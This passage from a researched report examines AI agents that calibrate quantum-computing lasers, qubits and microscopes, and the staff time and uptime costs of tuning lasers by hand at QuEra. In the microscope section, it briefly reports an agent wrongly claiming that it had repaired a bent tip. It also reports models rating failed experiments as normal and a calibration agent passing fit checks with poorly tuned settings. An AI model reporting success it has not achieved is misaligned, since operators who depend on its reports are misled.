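It goes further than QuEra's pilot in one respect, because the agent checked its work on atoms, while the pilot measured only the laser's light. To align the 420 nm beam, the agent measured how strongly the light shifted the atoms' energy in different parts of the array. It then moved a mirror slightly and measured again, repeating this until the beam was centred closely enough.

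*Vibe Calibration* compares an agent with experts on a chip with 112 superconducting qubits. Manufacturing varies from qubit to qubit, so each needs its own calibration. The agent had to find the frequency for reading out each qubit, the frequency and strength of the pulse that flips it, and how long the qubit keeps its state. It calibrated 108 of the 112 in 4.7 hours. Xu and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 18 to 24 hours for the whole chip, four to five times as long.

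Xu and colleagues compared the agent with one expert on 16 randomly chosen qubits. The agent took 0.6 hours and the expert took 3.8, and their results agreed within the measurement uncertainty for 14 of the 16. The other two differed in a readout setting, where the agent's choice gave a slightly higher gate fidelity. They report that the full run needed no human decisions, but its 4.7 hours include time spent reconnecting cables by hand.

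The agent's results for the full chip were not quite as good as the expert's:

| Measurement | Expert | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qubits with a valid relaxation time | 112 | 108 |
| Median relaxation time | 95.7 µs | 96.2 µs |
| Qubits with a valid dephasing time | 110 | 102 |
| Median dephasing time | 14.4 µs | 7.9 µs |

The relaxation time is how long a qubit stays in its excited state, and the dephasing time is how long a superposition keeps its phase. The second was shorter because the agent did not fine-tune the flux bias, the magnetic setting that determines a qubit's frequency. Near its highest value, the frequency depends on the magnetic flux Φ as

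f ≈ f_max − a(Φ − Φ₀)²

where a is a constant and Φ₀ is the flux at which the frequency peaks. A small fluctuation δΦ therefore changes the frequency by about

δf ≈ −2a(Φ − Φ₀)δΦ

which is zero at Φ₀. The expert set each qubit to this point, while the agent only came close, so magnetic noise disturbed its qubits more. The chip itself was no worse, but superpositions would last about half as long with the agent's settings. If the 18 to 24 hours allow for this fine-tuning, part of the agent's speed came from leaving it out.

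Two researchers, Cheng Ye and Pan Zhang, worked on both Beijing studies, so the studies are not fully independent evidence for Skills.

### Changing the method during an experiment

Claude's main contribution to QuEra's recovery program was a new structure. Sheng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report a similar contribution from GPT-5.5 in *Large Language Model Steering of Acousto-Optic Tweezer Arrays*. They wanted to make 100 optical tweezers in a 10 × 10 grid equally bright, but they could adjust only 20 radio signals, one for each row and one for each column.

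GPT-5.5 chose the method, ordinary software did the calculations, and a person approved every change. The first method corrected whole rows and columns. If a row's brightness was R times the average, the software changed the amplitude of its signal to

A_new = A_old × R^(−γ/2)

Brightness depends roughly on the square of the amplitude, so γ = 1 would correct the whole error in one round. The team used at most about 0.4 to avoid overshooting. At that value, a row that is 20% too bright ends up about 12% too bright, and the next round reduces the error further.

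This worked until the remaining errors no longer followed rows and columns. The model then recommended measuring how each of the 20 signals affected each of the 100 tweezers. The software put the results in a matrix J and looked for the change in the signals, Δu, that minimized

‖JΔu + y‖² + λ²‖Δu‖²

where y lists the brightness errors and u the signal amplitudes, both as logarithms. The first term is the error that would remain, and the second penalizes large changes, for which the matrix may no longer be accurate. When the equipment drifted, the model recommended measuring the matrix again.

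The variation in brightness (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell from 20.30% to about 2% with the first method and to 1.57% with the second. This took up to 30 rounds, not counting the measurements for the matrix. Each matrix needs at least 40 measurements because the team changed each signal in both directions.

The study's useful result is that GPT-5.5 recognized when one standard method had stopped working and picked a suitable replacement. All the techniques it recommended are standard, and a control engineer might well have chosen them, but a laboratory without one could benefit. The numbers do not show that the model was better than conventional feedback. Sheng and colleagues cite an earlier automatic method that reached an error of about 2% on another 10 × 10 array in roughly four minutes.

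### Deciding whether a measurement worked

An agent has to judge each result before it chooses the next step. *QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill in 18 models, using 243 sets of calibration plots, mostly from simulations. The models had to describe each plot, classify the outcome, explain it, decide whether a fitted curve was reliable, extract numbers and diagnose the calibration.

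The models described plots much better than they judged them. GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 out of 100 for describing plots but 54.7 for judging whether fits were reliable, a question with three possible answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average score of the general-purpose models, 72.3. Many of the errors were optimistic. When an experiment had run with poor settings, the models classified the result as normal 61% of the time.

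Examples helped the leading models. Cao and colleagues repeated three of the six tasks after showing the models labelled plots from the same kind of experiment. Gemini's average on these tasks rose from about 68 to 85, and Claude Opus 4.6 did equally well. Several open models got worse when they had to compare many plots. All these models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones probably score higher.

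NVIDIA, which led the benchmark, also makes a model for this purpose, Ising Calibration. The current version, 1.5, came out in July 2026. It scores 74.5 without examples and 81.2 with them, according to NVIDIA (2026), which tells users in the model card to have experts check its output. NVIDIA advertises an improvement of 86.68% over the previous version when the model has examples. Nearly all of this seems to come from changing the base model to Google's Gemma 4, which already scores 81.2 with examples before NVIDIA's training. The training does help without examples, raising the score from 68.8 to 74.5.

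Laboratories can avoid much of this problem by using numbers instead of pictures. The Skills in *Vibe Calibration* judge a fit mainly by R², the share of the variation in the data that the fitted curve explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)²/Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a measured value, ŷ is the curve's value at the same point and ȳ is the average of the measurements. The agent saves a new setting only if R² is above 0.9. If a measurement fails its check, the agent repeats it, returns to an earlier step or removes the qubit from the run.

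However, R² measures how well a curve fits the data, not how good the qubit is. A qubit with a short dephasing time can still produce a very clean curve. None of the criteria Xu and colleagues list for their Skills sets a minimum dephasing time, so the agent could pass every check with a flux bias that an expert would have kept adjusting.

Agents can also report failure too readily. When the Beijing agent wrote its own fitting script, it sometimes reported that an experiment had failed when only a single fit had. Its decisions became stable after the team required it to use the laboratory's existing routine, which retries the fit from different starting values.

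### From the microscope tests of 2025 to those of 2026

Some of the earliest careful tests of agents on real instruments used microscopes. In *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave four models 100 tasks with an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a tiny probe across it. GPT-4o succeeded 65% of the time and GPT-3.5 about a third of the time. GPT-4o's most common problem was faulty code, followed by failure to follow instructions. Small changes in a prompt's wording could change the results substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did poorly even though it had led earlier written tests about materials, so knowledge of a subject was a poor guide to skill with an instrument.

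By 2026, agents could complete a much longer job. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents repair the tip of a microscope that images individual atoms. The tip needs a single sharp point, which nobody can see directly. Operators reshape it with voltage pulses or by touching it to the sample, then take an image to see whether it has improved. The outcome is unpredictable. In one run, the first of two identical pulses made the tip worse and the second sharpened it.

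A person first taught the agent, which saved the lessons for later runs. GPT-5.6 Sol then repaired a deliberately damaged tip in 71 minutes without help. Claude Opus 5 repaired another in 116 minutes, although the motor that moves the tip across the sample had jammed. Claude's instructions mentioned the jam, so it made smaller moves and checked each one. An expert confirmed both repairs from the images. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini received the same instructions as Claude and failed.

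These tasks differ too much from those of 2025 for a direct comparison, and two successes are too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that succeeded a quarter of the time would succeed twice in a row one time in 16. But working unaided for an hour or more on an unpredictable instrument clearly goes beyond what agents did in the 2025 tests.

### Causes that the readings did not show

The agents' most instructive failures involved something their instructions didn't cover. In Beijing, the wavemeter once showed the cooling laser 107 MHz below its target frequency. The agent took a second reading seven seconds later, unprompted, and found the laser 565 MHz below target. The other five lasers had moved by less than 0.5 MHz. The readings showed that the problem affected only one laser, but not what had caused it, so the agent stopped and asked. An experimentalist had been adjusting that laser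 by hand.

This was the right response, because a program that automatically recovers any laser with the wrong frequency might have changed this one back while the person was still adjusting it. QuEra's customers will need a way to tell the recovery controller that somebody is working on the laser.

More reasoning would not have helped the Beijing agent. If A and B are two possible causes and d is the data, then

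P(A|d)/P(B|d) = [P(d|A)/P(d|B)] × [P(A)/P(B)]

If both causes would produce the same readings, the first factor on the right is 1, and the readings don't change the odds. The agent needs another source of information, such as a maintenance log, a camera or a person to ask.

In other cases the agent had useful evidence but missed it. When the microscope's motor first jammed, nobody told the agent, which guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal and ordered longer moves. Later it realized that the number of steps it had ordered did not show how far the tip had travelled. Cheng and colleagues then compared the agent's own images and found that 6,000 steps had moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres after the operator had told the agent about the jam and raised the motor's voltage. A better model, or a standing instruction to compare images after each move, could have revealed the jam earlier.

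Something similar happened at Genentech, where foam in protein samples caused errors that Claude mistook for software bugs. According to Anthropic, researchers had to guide Claude to recognize that the problem was physical and needed a physical solution. An agent that works through software may tend to look for the cause in software, and it can waste a whole night changing code that works.

A deliberately bent microscope tip was harder still. The agent first reported success, but the operator rejected that claim. It then tried all its procedures, noticed that the current was behaving oddly and stopped, but never worked out that the tip was bent. The operator then tried to repair the tip and also failed, so the agent's failure to repair it is weak evidence about its skill.

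The agent sometimes needed a person to adjust the equipment by hand. In another run, it searched for a clean part of the sample for 222 minutes before stopping and suggesting a new or reshaped tip. The operator instead rotated the sample holder, which has no software control, and the agent finished 29 minutes later. The tip had probably been nearly good enough all along.

### Conditions for success

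Four conditions recur in the successful cases. The evidence that they matter is only suggestive, because laboratories are more likely to report agents that work and nobody has tested the conditions one at a time.

Feedback was fast and clear for the tweezer team, which had a new camera image after every change, and for QuEra's agent, which could test a recovery in seconds. Weak signals take longer to measure. The uncertainty of an average falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of measurements, so a signal one third as strong needs nine times as many measurements for the same clarity. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 Sol helps run quantum computing experiments* (2026) describes this effect at MIT, where Beatriz Yankelevich, a graduate student, had the model calibrate a chip with six superconducting qubits. The model needed little help when signals were clear, but it took longer and sometimes needed an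 experienced researcher when they were weak or noisy. The group now leaves agents running overnight, but OpenAI gives no measured time saving and says experts may still find the best settings faster.

The instruments differ in how easily an agent can undo or repair its mistakes. QuEra's system restored the previous settings when a lock dropped, and Sheng and colleagues went back to earlier settings when an update made the tweezers less even. The microscope agents could not undo a voltage pulse, but they could try another, so a bad pulse only wasted time. Foam in a protein sample is worse because the sample may be hard to replace. A titanium-sapphire laser falls in between, because hysteresis can prevent a simple reset from working, but a good recovery program can still restore the laser.

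**Limits outside the model.** The control program for the mirrors in Beijing caps each step at 2 volts, whatever the agent requests. *Vibe Calibration*'s flux procedure drafts its changes and requires approval before it applies them. That may be why the flux bias stayed untuned in a run without human intervention, though Xu and colleagues do not give a reason. The microscope's operators had blocked the agent from raising the jammed motor's voltage, a common remedy, so a person had to do it. Strict limits prevent damage but require people to step in more often. *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control* (2026) argues that dedicated algorithms should enforce hardware limits and do well-defined calculations such as curve fitting, because they are more reproducible than a language model. The Beijing agent's trouble with its own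 fitting script supports this.

**Experts defined success.** Sheng and colleagues fixed their image analysis before they compared settings, so that a change in the analysis could not look like an improvement in the tweezers. The microscope team had an expert inspect the final images instead of relying on the agent's report. The definition of success has to include everything that matters to the user, which for a laser in a quantum computer means good gates as well as the right frequency and low noise.

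## What hand calibration costs in staff time and downtime

The value of automating laser tuning depends on how much staff time and downtime the manual work requires now. QuEra has published how long a specialist spends on each task, but not how often the tasks arise, so outsiders can only estimate the total.

### Specialist time per task

A specialist spends 5 to 10 minutes on each recovery of a laser, which can be needed at any hour, and 15 to 30 minutes on each tune. Commissioning a laser at a new wavelength takes the specialist weeks. QuEra doesn't say whether every new machine needs those weeks or only the first laser at a given wavelength.

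QuEra has not disclosed how often severe failures happen, how often a laser needs tuning, how many lasers a machine contains or what upkeep costs per site. Its president, Takuya Kitagawa, says only that keeping the machines at peak performance is expensive even for QuEra.

These gaps matter because the weekly staff time for recovery and tuning is a product of several unknowns:

H = M × L × (r·t_r + u·t_u)

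Here M is the number of machines and L is the number of lasers in each. Each laser has r severe failures a week, which take t_r each to fix, and needs u tunes a week, which take t_u each. As an illustration, suppose QuEra runs ten machines with six lasers each and tunes every laser once a week. The table shows the total for two assumed failure rates.

| Severe failures per laser | 5-minute recovery, 15-minute tune | 10-minute recovery, 30-minute tune |
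|---|---|---|
| One a week | 20 hours a week | 40 hours a week |
| One every 20 hours | 57 hours a week | 114 hours a week |

The fleet could therefore need half of one specialist's time or nearly three full-time specialists, depending on numbers that QuEra has not published.

The testbed laser had 43 spontaneous mode hops during the pilot, which gives a rough idea of the failure rate. QuEra says only that the pilot lasted weeks. If it lasted four to twelve weeks, the laser hopped once every 16 to 47 hours on average. A laser at a quieter site may hop less often.

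Poor tuning also creates recovery work. Before Claude tuned the testbed, the lock dropped 1.6 times an hour, and an expert would have spent 8 to 16 minutes of every hour restoring it by hand.

### From repair time to availability

Availability is the share of time in which a machine can run jobs. If failures are the only interruptions, it equals

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

where MTBF is the mean time between failures, meaning the average running time before the machine stops, and MTTR is the mean time to repair. The repair time includes everything between the failure and the next job, such as noticing the problem and getting somebody to the machine.

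The next table assumes one severe lock loss every 20 hours of running. It compares a specialist already on site, one who needs an hour to arrive, and the recovery controller at its slowest measured speed.

| Who restores the lock | Repair time | Availability | Downtime per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist on site | 10 minutes | 99.2% | 83 minutes |
| Specialist an hour away | 70 minutes | 94.5% | 9.3 hours |
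| Recovery controller | 14 seconds | 99.98% | 2 minutes |

Travel accounts for 60 of the 70 minutes in the second case. A specialist who could fix the laser instantly on arrival would raise availability only to 95.2%. Having the specialist in the building would raise it to 99.2%, and the controller's extra speed would then add less than one percentage point. Most of the benefit comes from not waiting for a person, so a much slower program would be nearly as good. One that took 150 seconds and always worked would give 99.8%.

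Reliability matters more than speed, because a specialist may have to travel to the machine whenever a recovery fails. QuEra's hand-written script took about 150 seconds but worked only 58% of the time. If a specialist an hour away had to fix the other 42%, the average repair would take 32 minutes and availability would be 97.4%. The controller missed 5 of its 700 trials. If each miss led to a 70-minute call-out, the misses would add 30 seconds to the average repair, twice as long as the recovery itself, and availability would be 99.94%. That estimate may be too pessimistic, since QuEra reports that after all five misses the lock was back on target before the next trial.

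A machine with six such lasers, each failing once every 20 hours, would stop every 3.3 hours on average. Availability would fall to 95% with a specialist on site and 74% with one an hour away, but would stay at 99.9% with the controller. Aquila uses six wavelengths, though its lasers probably don't all fail equally often.

A long calculation can be interrupted even on a machine with high availability. If failures occur at random, the chance of running for a time t without one is e^(−t/MTBF), where MTBF is the mean time between failures. With an MTBF of 20 hours, a 24-hour run has a 30% chance of avoiding interruption, however quickly the laser recovers. Raising that chance to 90% would take an MTBF of about 228 hours. Long calculations therefore need better tuning, which can lengthen the time between failures, as well as automatic recovery, which shortens the repair time.

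### What Aquila's uptime figure covers

QuEra reports uptime above 99% for Aquila but doesn't define "uptime" in its August announcement or its *Unlocking the Power of Quantum Computing as a Service* (2025), which also gives a 99% figure. QuEra most likely means that Aquila was working for 99% of the hours when it was open to customers, which have never covered the whole week.

Aquila opened in November 2022 with 10 hours of access a week. QuEra raised this to 48 hours in August 2023 and to more than 100 that November. By June 2025 it was scheduled for 130 of the week's 168 hours. If the machine was up for 99% of those 130 hours, customers could use it for about 77% of the week.

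Two published timetables show how QuEra used the remaining time at an earlier stage. AWS's *Submit an analog program using QuEra Aquila* includes an example from January 2024 that lists 107 hours a week. The calendar in QuEra's *Aquila, Our 256-qubit quantum Computer* totals 111 hours, with one-hour gaps on several days. The gaps are probably calibration breaks, because a note about the older 48-hour schedule describes four breaks of that length.

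On the calendar, converted to Boston time, Aquila runs customers' jobs six nights a week and through most of the weekend. It closes to customers during the working day on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, so engineers can do planned work during normal hours, but an unexpected failure is likely to happen when they are at home. Sergio Cantu of QuEra described "people driving at 2 am to fix a laser lock".

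The uptime figure also limits how often such call-outs can happen. One percent of 130 hours is 78 minutes, enough for about one 70-minute call-out a week and little else. If QuEra counts uptime over scheduled hours, Aquila's severe laser failures must be much rarer than one every 20 hours, or specialists must usually reach the machine faster than in the example. Either way, perfect laser recovery could add at most one percentage point to Aquila's uptime, so its main benefit for this machine would be fewer trips at night.

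AWS's *Amazon Braket Service Level Agreement* (2022) promises 99.9% monthly uptime for simulators, which are ordinary computers that imitate quantum ones, but makes no commitment for quantum hardware. It therefore doesn't settle what counts as downtime for Aquila. It calculates uptime from the share of customers' requests that don't fail in each five-minute interval, and it counts an interval without requests as fully available. This method would miss most of Aquila's downtime, because customers can queue jobs while the machine is closed, and those requests would succeed even if it were off all day.

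### Paying for someone to be nearby

A machine near its builders can have excellent uptime, but the availability formula doesn't include the staff needed to keep repairs short. QuEra can keep Aquila running by having enough experts nearby, and the uptime figure would be the same if half as many could do the job.

QuEra's careers page lists an approximate base salary of $128,000 to $208,000, plus equity, for a Laser Systems Engineer in Boston. Over a standard year of 2,080 hours, that is about $62 to $100 an hour. A ten-minute recovery therefore costs $10 to $17 in salary, and a half-hour tune costs $31 to $50. At one failure every 20 hours, recoveries on one laser would take about 72 hours a year and cost $4,400 to $7,200.

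Having a specialist on site at all times costs far more. A week has 168 hours, so one post needs 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sick leave. Their base salaries would total about $540,000 to $870,000 a year. In the example with one laser, they would spend 83 minutes a week restoring the lock. They could do other work the rest of the time, but a customer with a single machine may not have enough for several laser specialists.

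In Boston, the same people can look after Aquila, develop new lasers and build the next machine, so QuEra can spread their cost across many projects. An on-call rota is also much cheaper than a night shift, if the specialists live close enough. A customer far from QuEra has neither advantage. It can employ its own specialist, pay QuEra to station one there or accept longer outages.

Remote operation is a cheaper compromise if software can move all the necessary controls. If a specialist needed 15 minutes to log in and 10 to recover the laser, availability in the example would be 98.0%, much higher than with an hour's drive. Staff in Boston could cover nights in Tsukuba, where AIST has its QuEra machine, because their working day falls during the Japanese night. The late-night drives suggest that remote control could not fix some failures of QuEra's existing lasers. On the testbed, though,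 the controller recovers the laser entirely through software, so a person with the same access should be able to do so from anywhere.

### What the staff do

QuEra's job advertisements list the tasks for which it wants more staff, and much of this work goes beyond restoring a lock. The advertisements don't show how many people the company employs or how those people divide their time.

QuEra's laser team looks after lasers at sites in the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom. Its engineers design stabilization systems, align optical fibres, prepare lasers for shipping, install them and find the causes of unplanned downtime. QuEra also wants them to use AI agents to reduce the work per machine, for example through autonomous laser locking.

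A separate advertisement for a *Laser Systems Engineer* describes an operations role, with the same pay range, focused on keeping installed lasers running. The engineer leads the response when a laser fails, supervises the manufacturer's visits and sends faulty units back for repair. The job includes occasional international travel. Software could take over some of the diagnosis, but a person would still have to pack the broken laser and install its replacement.

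Building more machines also adds manual work. In May 2026, QuEra's *Laser Systems Specialist* (2026) job listing advertised for a technician to assemble and install laser systems, whose parts are often fragile, expensive and slow to replace. QuEra's *Sr. Control System Engineer/Site Reliability Engineer (SRE)* (2026) listing covers similar work on the electronics and software that control the machines.

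Calibration engineers mostly write software. They design measurements of the machine's settings, fit curves to the results and build programs that repeat the process on other machines, according to QuEra's *Quantum Calibration Engineer, Quantum Computing Services* (2026). QuEra advertised this job in Boston and, in February 2026, in Tsukuba. The Tsukuba advertisement describes the job as based at the Boston headquarters, presumably because QuEra reused the text, so it is only weak evidence of how many calibration staff the Japanese site needs.

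QuEra was already planning to use AI for more of this work before it announced the laser results. QuEra's *AI for Quantum Operations Lead* (2026), posted in June, describes a role managing AI projects in calibration, fault diagnosis, drift prediction and recovery. The AI may recommend changes or optimize settings within limits, while conventional software keeps control of timing, hardware limits and safety. QuEra will judge the work by whether it reduces calibration effort, diagnosis time, failures caused by drift or recovery time. Publishing those measurements for its live machines would fill many of the gaps in its current figures.

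### A superconducting machine that calibrates itself

The best published example of unattended calibration at a customer's site involves a different type of quantum computer from QuEra's. *First Practical Experiences Integrating Quantum Computers with HPC Resources* (Mansfield, Echavarria and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine with 20 superconducting qubits at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich. The machine ran for more than 100 days without anyone intervening in its calibration, and its measured fidelities stayed consistent over 146 days. Several of the researchers work for IQM, the machine's manufacturer.

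The machine regularly runs standard test calculations on its qubits, and unusual results can indicate that it needs recalibration. The supercomputing centre schedules recalibration so that it doesn't interrupt important jobs, and chooses between a 40-minute procedure and a 100-minute one that gives better performance.

This removes the specialist from routine calibration, but the machine still can't run jobs while it calibrates. Mansfield and colleagues don't report an availability figure. If the centre ran one procedure a day, the short one would take 2.8% of the time and the long one 6.9%, more than Aquila's total reported downtime. But the centre can schedule these interruptions, which makes them less disruptive than unexpected failures.

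Staff still add about ten litres of liquid nitrogen each week, and the machine needs a day of maintenance about every six months. A cooling failure causes much longer delays. The processor normally operates at 0.01 degrees above absolute zero, and within two minutes of a fault it can become warm enough to need a full recalibration. Cooling it down again takes two to five days. One five-day outage a year would reduce availability by 1.4 percentage points and take as much time as 720 ten-minute laser recoveries.

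### Quandela's photonic machine

Quandela, a French company, built a quantum computer whose qubits are single particles of light. *One nine availability of a Photonic Quantum Computer on the Cloud* (Maring, Fyrillas and colleagues, 2023) reports that the machine was available to outside users for 92% of its first six months online, starting in November 2022. At the time, most other cloud quantum computers were available only one to four days a week. The result is old, but the paper explains unusually well how Quandela achieved it.

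Every hour, the machine spent a few minutes measuring 92 properties, such as temperatures and how much light got through the optics. If an important value crossed a threshold, the system alerted the staff. Feedback loops corrected five sources of drift, including changes in the power of the laser that makes the light source emit photons. The loops changed one setting at a time in fixed steps, because measurement noise was less likely to cause errors in such a simple search.

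Quandela counted the hourly calibration as downtime. If each calibration took three minutes, it used 5% of the time. Quandela also reserved four hours a week for maintenance, which is another 2.4%. If that counted as downtime too, calibration and maintenance would explain nearly all of the 8% total. Unplanned failures may therefore have caused very little downtime, and a company that excluded planned work could have reported about 99% uptime for the same machine. So Quandela's 92% and Aquila's 99% don't show which machine was more reliable.

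### What carries over to machines that depend on lasers

Scheduled calibration is useful for any quantum computer whose settings drift, and Aquila seems to use it already. However, a laser can mode-hop between calibrations. If it hopped at a random time and the machine checked it only once a day, the fault would go unnoticed for 12 hours on average. A laser-based machine therefore needs continuous monitoring and a recovery program that can start immediately.

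Maring and colleagues warn that some faults leave the machine running but make its results inconsistent, and the user may not notice. A laser locked to the wrong mode could cause the same problem. Their machine ran parts of a larger test on its qubits every two hours, when no customer was using it. Similar tests on atoms could catch a laser fault that the wavemeter missed.

The record of more than 100 days is harder to apply to neutral-atom machines. Superconducting qubits respond to microwaves from electronic sources, which don't have the many competing modes of a titanium-sapphire laser. Mansfield and colleagues add that people may need to clean or realign a neutral-atom machine's optics by hand. IQM competes with the makers of such machines, but QuEra's own advertisements for staff to align fibres support the point. The optical clocks that relocked their lasers automatically are a closer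 comparison.

Machines like QuEra's cool their atoms with lasers, so they don't need days to cool a large refrigerator after a power cut. But a power cut can make every laser lose its lock at once. One specialist who needed ten minutes per laser would take an hour to restore six, while automatic controllers could work on them in parallel, as long as the lasers had warmed up and nothing was broken.

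Future customers are starting to plan for these demands. *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (Bennink, Blume-Kohout and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the US Department of Energy install its first scientifically useful quantum computers in 2028. It calls for automated recalibration, scheduled maintenance, staff with new skills, and uptime measures that the laboratories would develop with manufacturers. Deciding which parts to build as modules that staff could replace is still an unsolved research problem, according to the blueprint. In a laser-based machine, such modules could let a technician swap a faulty laser without waiting for a specialist to rebuild and align it on site.

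## Whether automated tuning speeds up deployments

Automating laser work will let QuEra deploy more machines only if specialists' time is what limits it now. The company's argument, pieced together from its two August publications, has five steps:

1. Each generation of machine has more lasers than the last.
2. QuEra will install more machines at customers' sites.
3. The number of people who can look after the lasers will not grow as fast.
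4. Automation can do most of these people's laser work.
5. QuEra can therefore install and support more machines.

This is a convincing argument that automated tuning would help QuEra support machines far from Boston. It is a weaker basis for predicting how many machines QuEra will deploy, because specialists' time is only one of several limits, and most of the machines QuEra has announced for the next few years will not be at customers' sites.

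### The machines at stake

QuEra (2026) describes Libra as its first fault-tolerant machine, which means it corrects errors fast enough to run long calculations. Ten days after announcing Libra, QuEra described a larger successor (QuEra, 2026). Libra's physical qubit count comes from QuEra's *From Megaquop to Gigaquop* (2026).

| Machine | Physical qubits | Logical qubits | Access | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
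| Aquila | 256 | None | Amazon Braket | Since 2022 |
| Gemini-class | 260 | Number not specified | On-premises at AIST | Delivered by 2025 |
| Libra | Just over 10,000 | Over 256 | Amazon Braket | 2028 |
| Libra's successor | Over 20,000 | Over 1,000 | At QuEra first | 2028 to 2029 |

The June announcements mention only one customer site, AIST's. QuEra names the computer maker HPE as its partner for connecting on-premises machines to supercomputers, but the August press release gives no site, date or number of machines for that partnership. In December 2026, QuEra signed a memorandum of understanding with the Japanese technology company NEC that covers a possible joint study of industrial applications, not an order for a machine (QuEra, 2026).

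QuEra will offer Libra through the cloud. It will keep the fault-tolerant systems it builds before Libra in-house, where selected partners can use them. A cloud machine can serve many customers from one place, so QuEra can add customers without necessarily adding sites. If Libra is near QuEra's engineers, as Aquila is, it will not need a laser specialist in another city. Yuval Boger, QuEra's chief commercial officer, says cloud access lets organizations experiment long before they need to own hardware.

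Automated laser tuning could still help with these machines by freeing engineers to work on the next one. But the full argument about distant sites applies mainly to Gemini-class machines, and later to any version of Libra that QuEra sells for installation at a customer's site.

### Lasers, atoms and specialists

Libra will have about 40 times as many atoms as a Gemini-class machine, but it won't need 40 times as many lasers. One laser beam can form hundreds of tweezers, and the lasers that drive gates can illuminate many atoms at once. The total light needed does grow with the number of atoms. At the same power per tweezer, 10,000 tweezers need about 17 times as much light as Aquila's 600. QuEra could supply the extra light with more lasers, stronger lasers or less wasteful optics.

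Extra trapping lasers would probably add little specialist work, because a trapping laser can often run without a lock. New functions may add more work. Ivezic, a quantum security consultant, describes a 3,000-qubit system that ran for over two hours by continuously replacing lost atoms with new ones delivered on moving lattices of laser light (Ivezic, 2026, *QuEra Announces Libra*). Libra will need something similar for long programs. QuEra has not published laser counts for any of these machines. The specialist work per machine probably rises with each generation, but much more slowly than the number of atoms.

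QuEra can also train more specialists, although learning how a particular laser behaves takes time. For one laser engineering job, it accepts a bachelor's degree in optics, physics or engineering, or equivalent hands-on experience. The shortage is most serious at small, distant sites, which don't have enough work to keep an expert busy.

### How much specialist work automation could remove

Suppose laser recovery and tuning take up a share p of the specialist time that each machine needs, and automation removes a fraction r of that share. The same staff could then support

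1 / (1 − pr)

times as many machines. The table assumes that automation removes 90% of the laser work.

| Laser work as a share of specialist time | Machines the same staff could support |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times as many |
| 50% | 1.8 times as many |
| 80% | 3.6 times as many |

QuEra has not published the share of staff time spent on laser tuning, and its job advertisements list many other tasks. If the share is 20%, even perfect automation would let the same staff deploy only a quarter more machines.

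Automation would save more work if machines used more lasers. For example, if a machine needs 10 hours of laser work and 10 hours of other work a week, doubling its lasers would raise the total from 20 hours to 30. Automating 90% of the laser work would cut that to 12. Automation could therefore let QuEra build more complicated machines without more staff for each. This benefit is more modest than faster deployment, but more certain.

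The 90% figure is an assumption. The pilot covered one laser at two wavelengths, and other types of laser fail in different ways. The recovery controller also can't replace a worn-out part or clean a lens.

### Commissioning, support and availability

"Faster deployment" could mean that QuEra installs each machine sooner, supports it more cheaply or keeps it running more of the time. The pilot's results have different implications for each.

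Commissioning has the most direct effect on an installation date, and QuEra's results look dramatic, with one night replacing weeks. The second wavelength was also a realistic choice, since QuEra says it is directly relevant to the gates its machines run. But an installation takes as long as its longest chain of dependent tasks. Suppose a machine takes 26 weeks to build and install, including three weeks of finding laser settings. Cutting those three weeks to one night would shorten the project by about 11% if everything else had to wait for the lasers, but would not shorten it at all if another team was still building the vacuum system.

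If commissioning takes weeks only for the first laser at a new wavelength, automation would speed up the design of a new generation of quantum computers more than the installation of further copies of an existing one.

The strongest case for automated tuning speeding up deployments is that it reduces the support each site needs. A customer that doesn't need a resident laser specialist has lower costs and one fewer post to fill, and QuEra can look after more sites with the same team. This could persuade some customers to buy a machine they would otherwise reject. The customer will save less if the site still needs someone for other jobs, as QuEra's advertisement for a quantum scientist in Tsukuba suggests.

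Availability would improve most at distant sites, while Aquila has little to gain. Higher availability makes each machine more valuable but doesn't add machines. That may be enough for a cloud service, because customers who want more computing time don't care whether it comes from a second machine or from less downtime on the first.

### Laser errors in long calculations

A laser failure could ruin a program that has been running on Libra for hours or days, leaving the customer with a result as useless as one spoiled by a logical error. QuEra's engineers therefore speak of a "laser error rate" as well as a logical error rate, and abbreviate both to LER.

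QuEra gives no value or unit for the laser error rate. A natural choice is λ, the average number of lock drops per hour, or one divided by the mean time between drops. A run of t hours then survives with probability

P = e^(−λt)

The table uses three values of λ: the testbed's rate before Claude tuned the lock, the highest rate consistent with the 19-hour soak test at 95% confidence, and one drop a week.

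| Rate of lock drops | 15-minute run | 2-hour run | 24-hour run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 an hour | 67% | 4% | Practically zero |
| 0.16 an hour | 96% | 73% | 2% |
| One a week | 99.9% | 99% | 87% |

The 2% figure is a worst case, and the laser's true rate of drops may be far lower. But QuEra can't yet promise that a day-long run would finish.

A longer test would settle this. To show with 95% confidence that a run of length t has at least a probability P of surviving, the lock has to hold without a drop for

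T = t × ln(0.05) / ln(P)

For a 90% chance, T is about 28 times the length of the run, or four weeks for a 24-hour run. QuEra could save time by testing several identical lasers at once, since ten lasers running for three days give about as many laser-hours as one laser running for a month. The lasers' drop rates also add up within a machine, so if six lasers each dropped once a week, only 42% of 24-hour runs would finish.

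### Why fast recovery does not rescue a run

An ordinary supercomputer can save its progress every few minutes and resume after a failure, but a quantum computer can't, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied. The qubits must hold their state through an interruption for the computation to continue.

Suppose their superpositions last about 5 seconds. After a pause of length t, the chance that a waiting qubit has a phase error, meaning a flip in the sign between the two parts of its superposition, is

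(1 − e^(−t/5)) / 2

The controller's fastest recovery takes 0.9 seconds, and a pause that long gives an error rate of about 8%. Error correction typically stops helping at around 1%, so the machine would have to resume within about a tenth of a second. The controller is therefore fast enough to keep a queue of jobs moving but too slow to save a calculation that needs the failed laser.

Fast recovery does let the machine start again sooner. If every drop forces a restart and each recovery takes R hours, the average time to complete the run is

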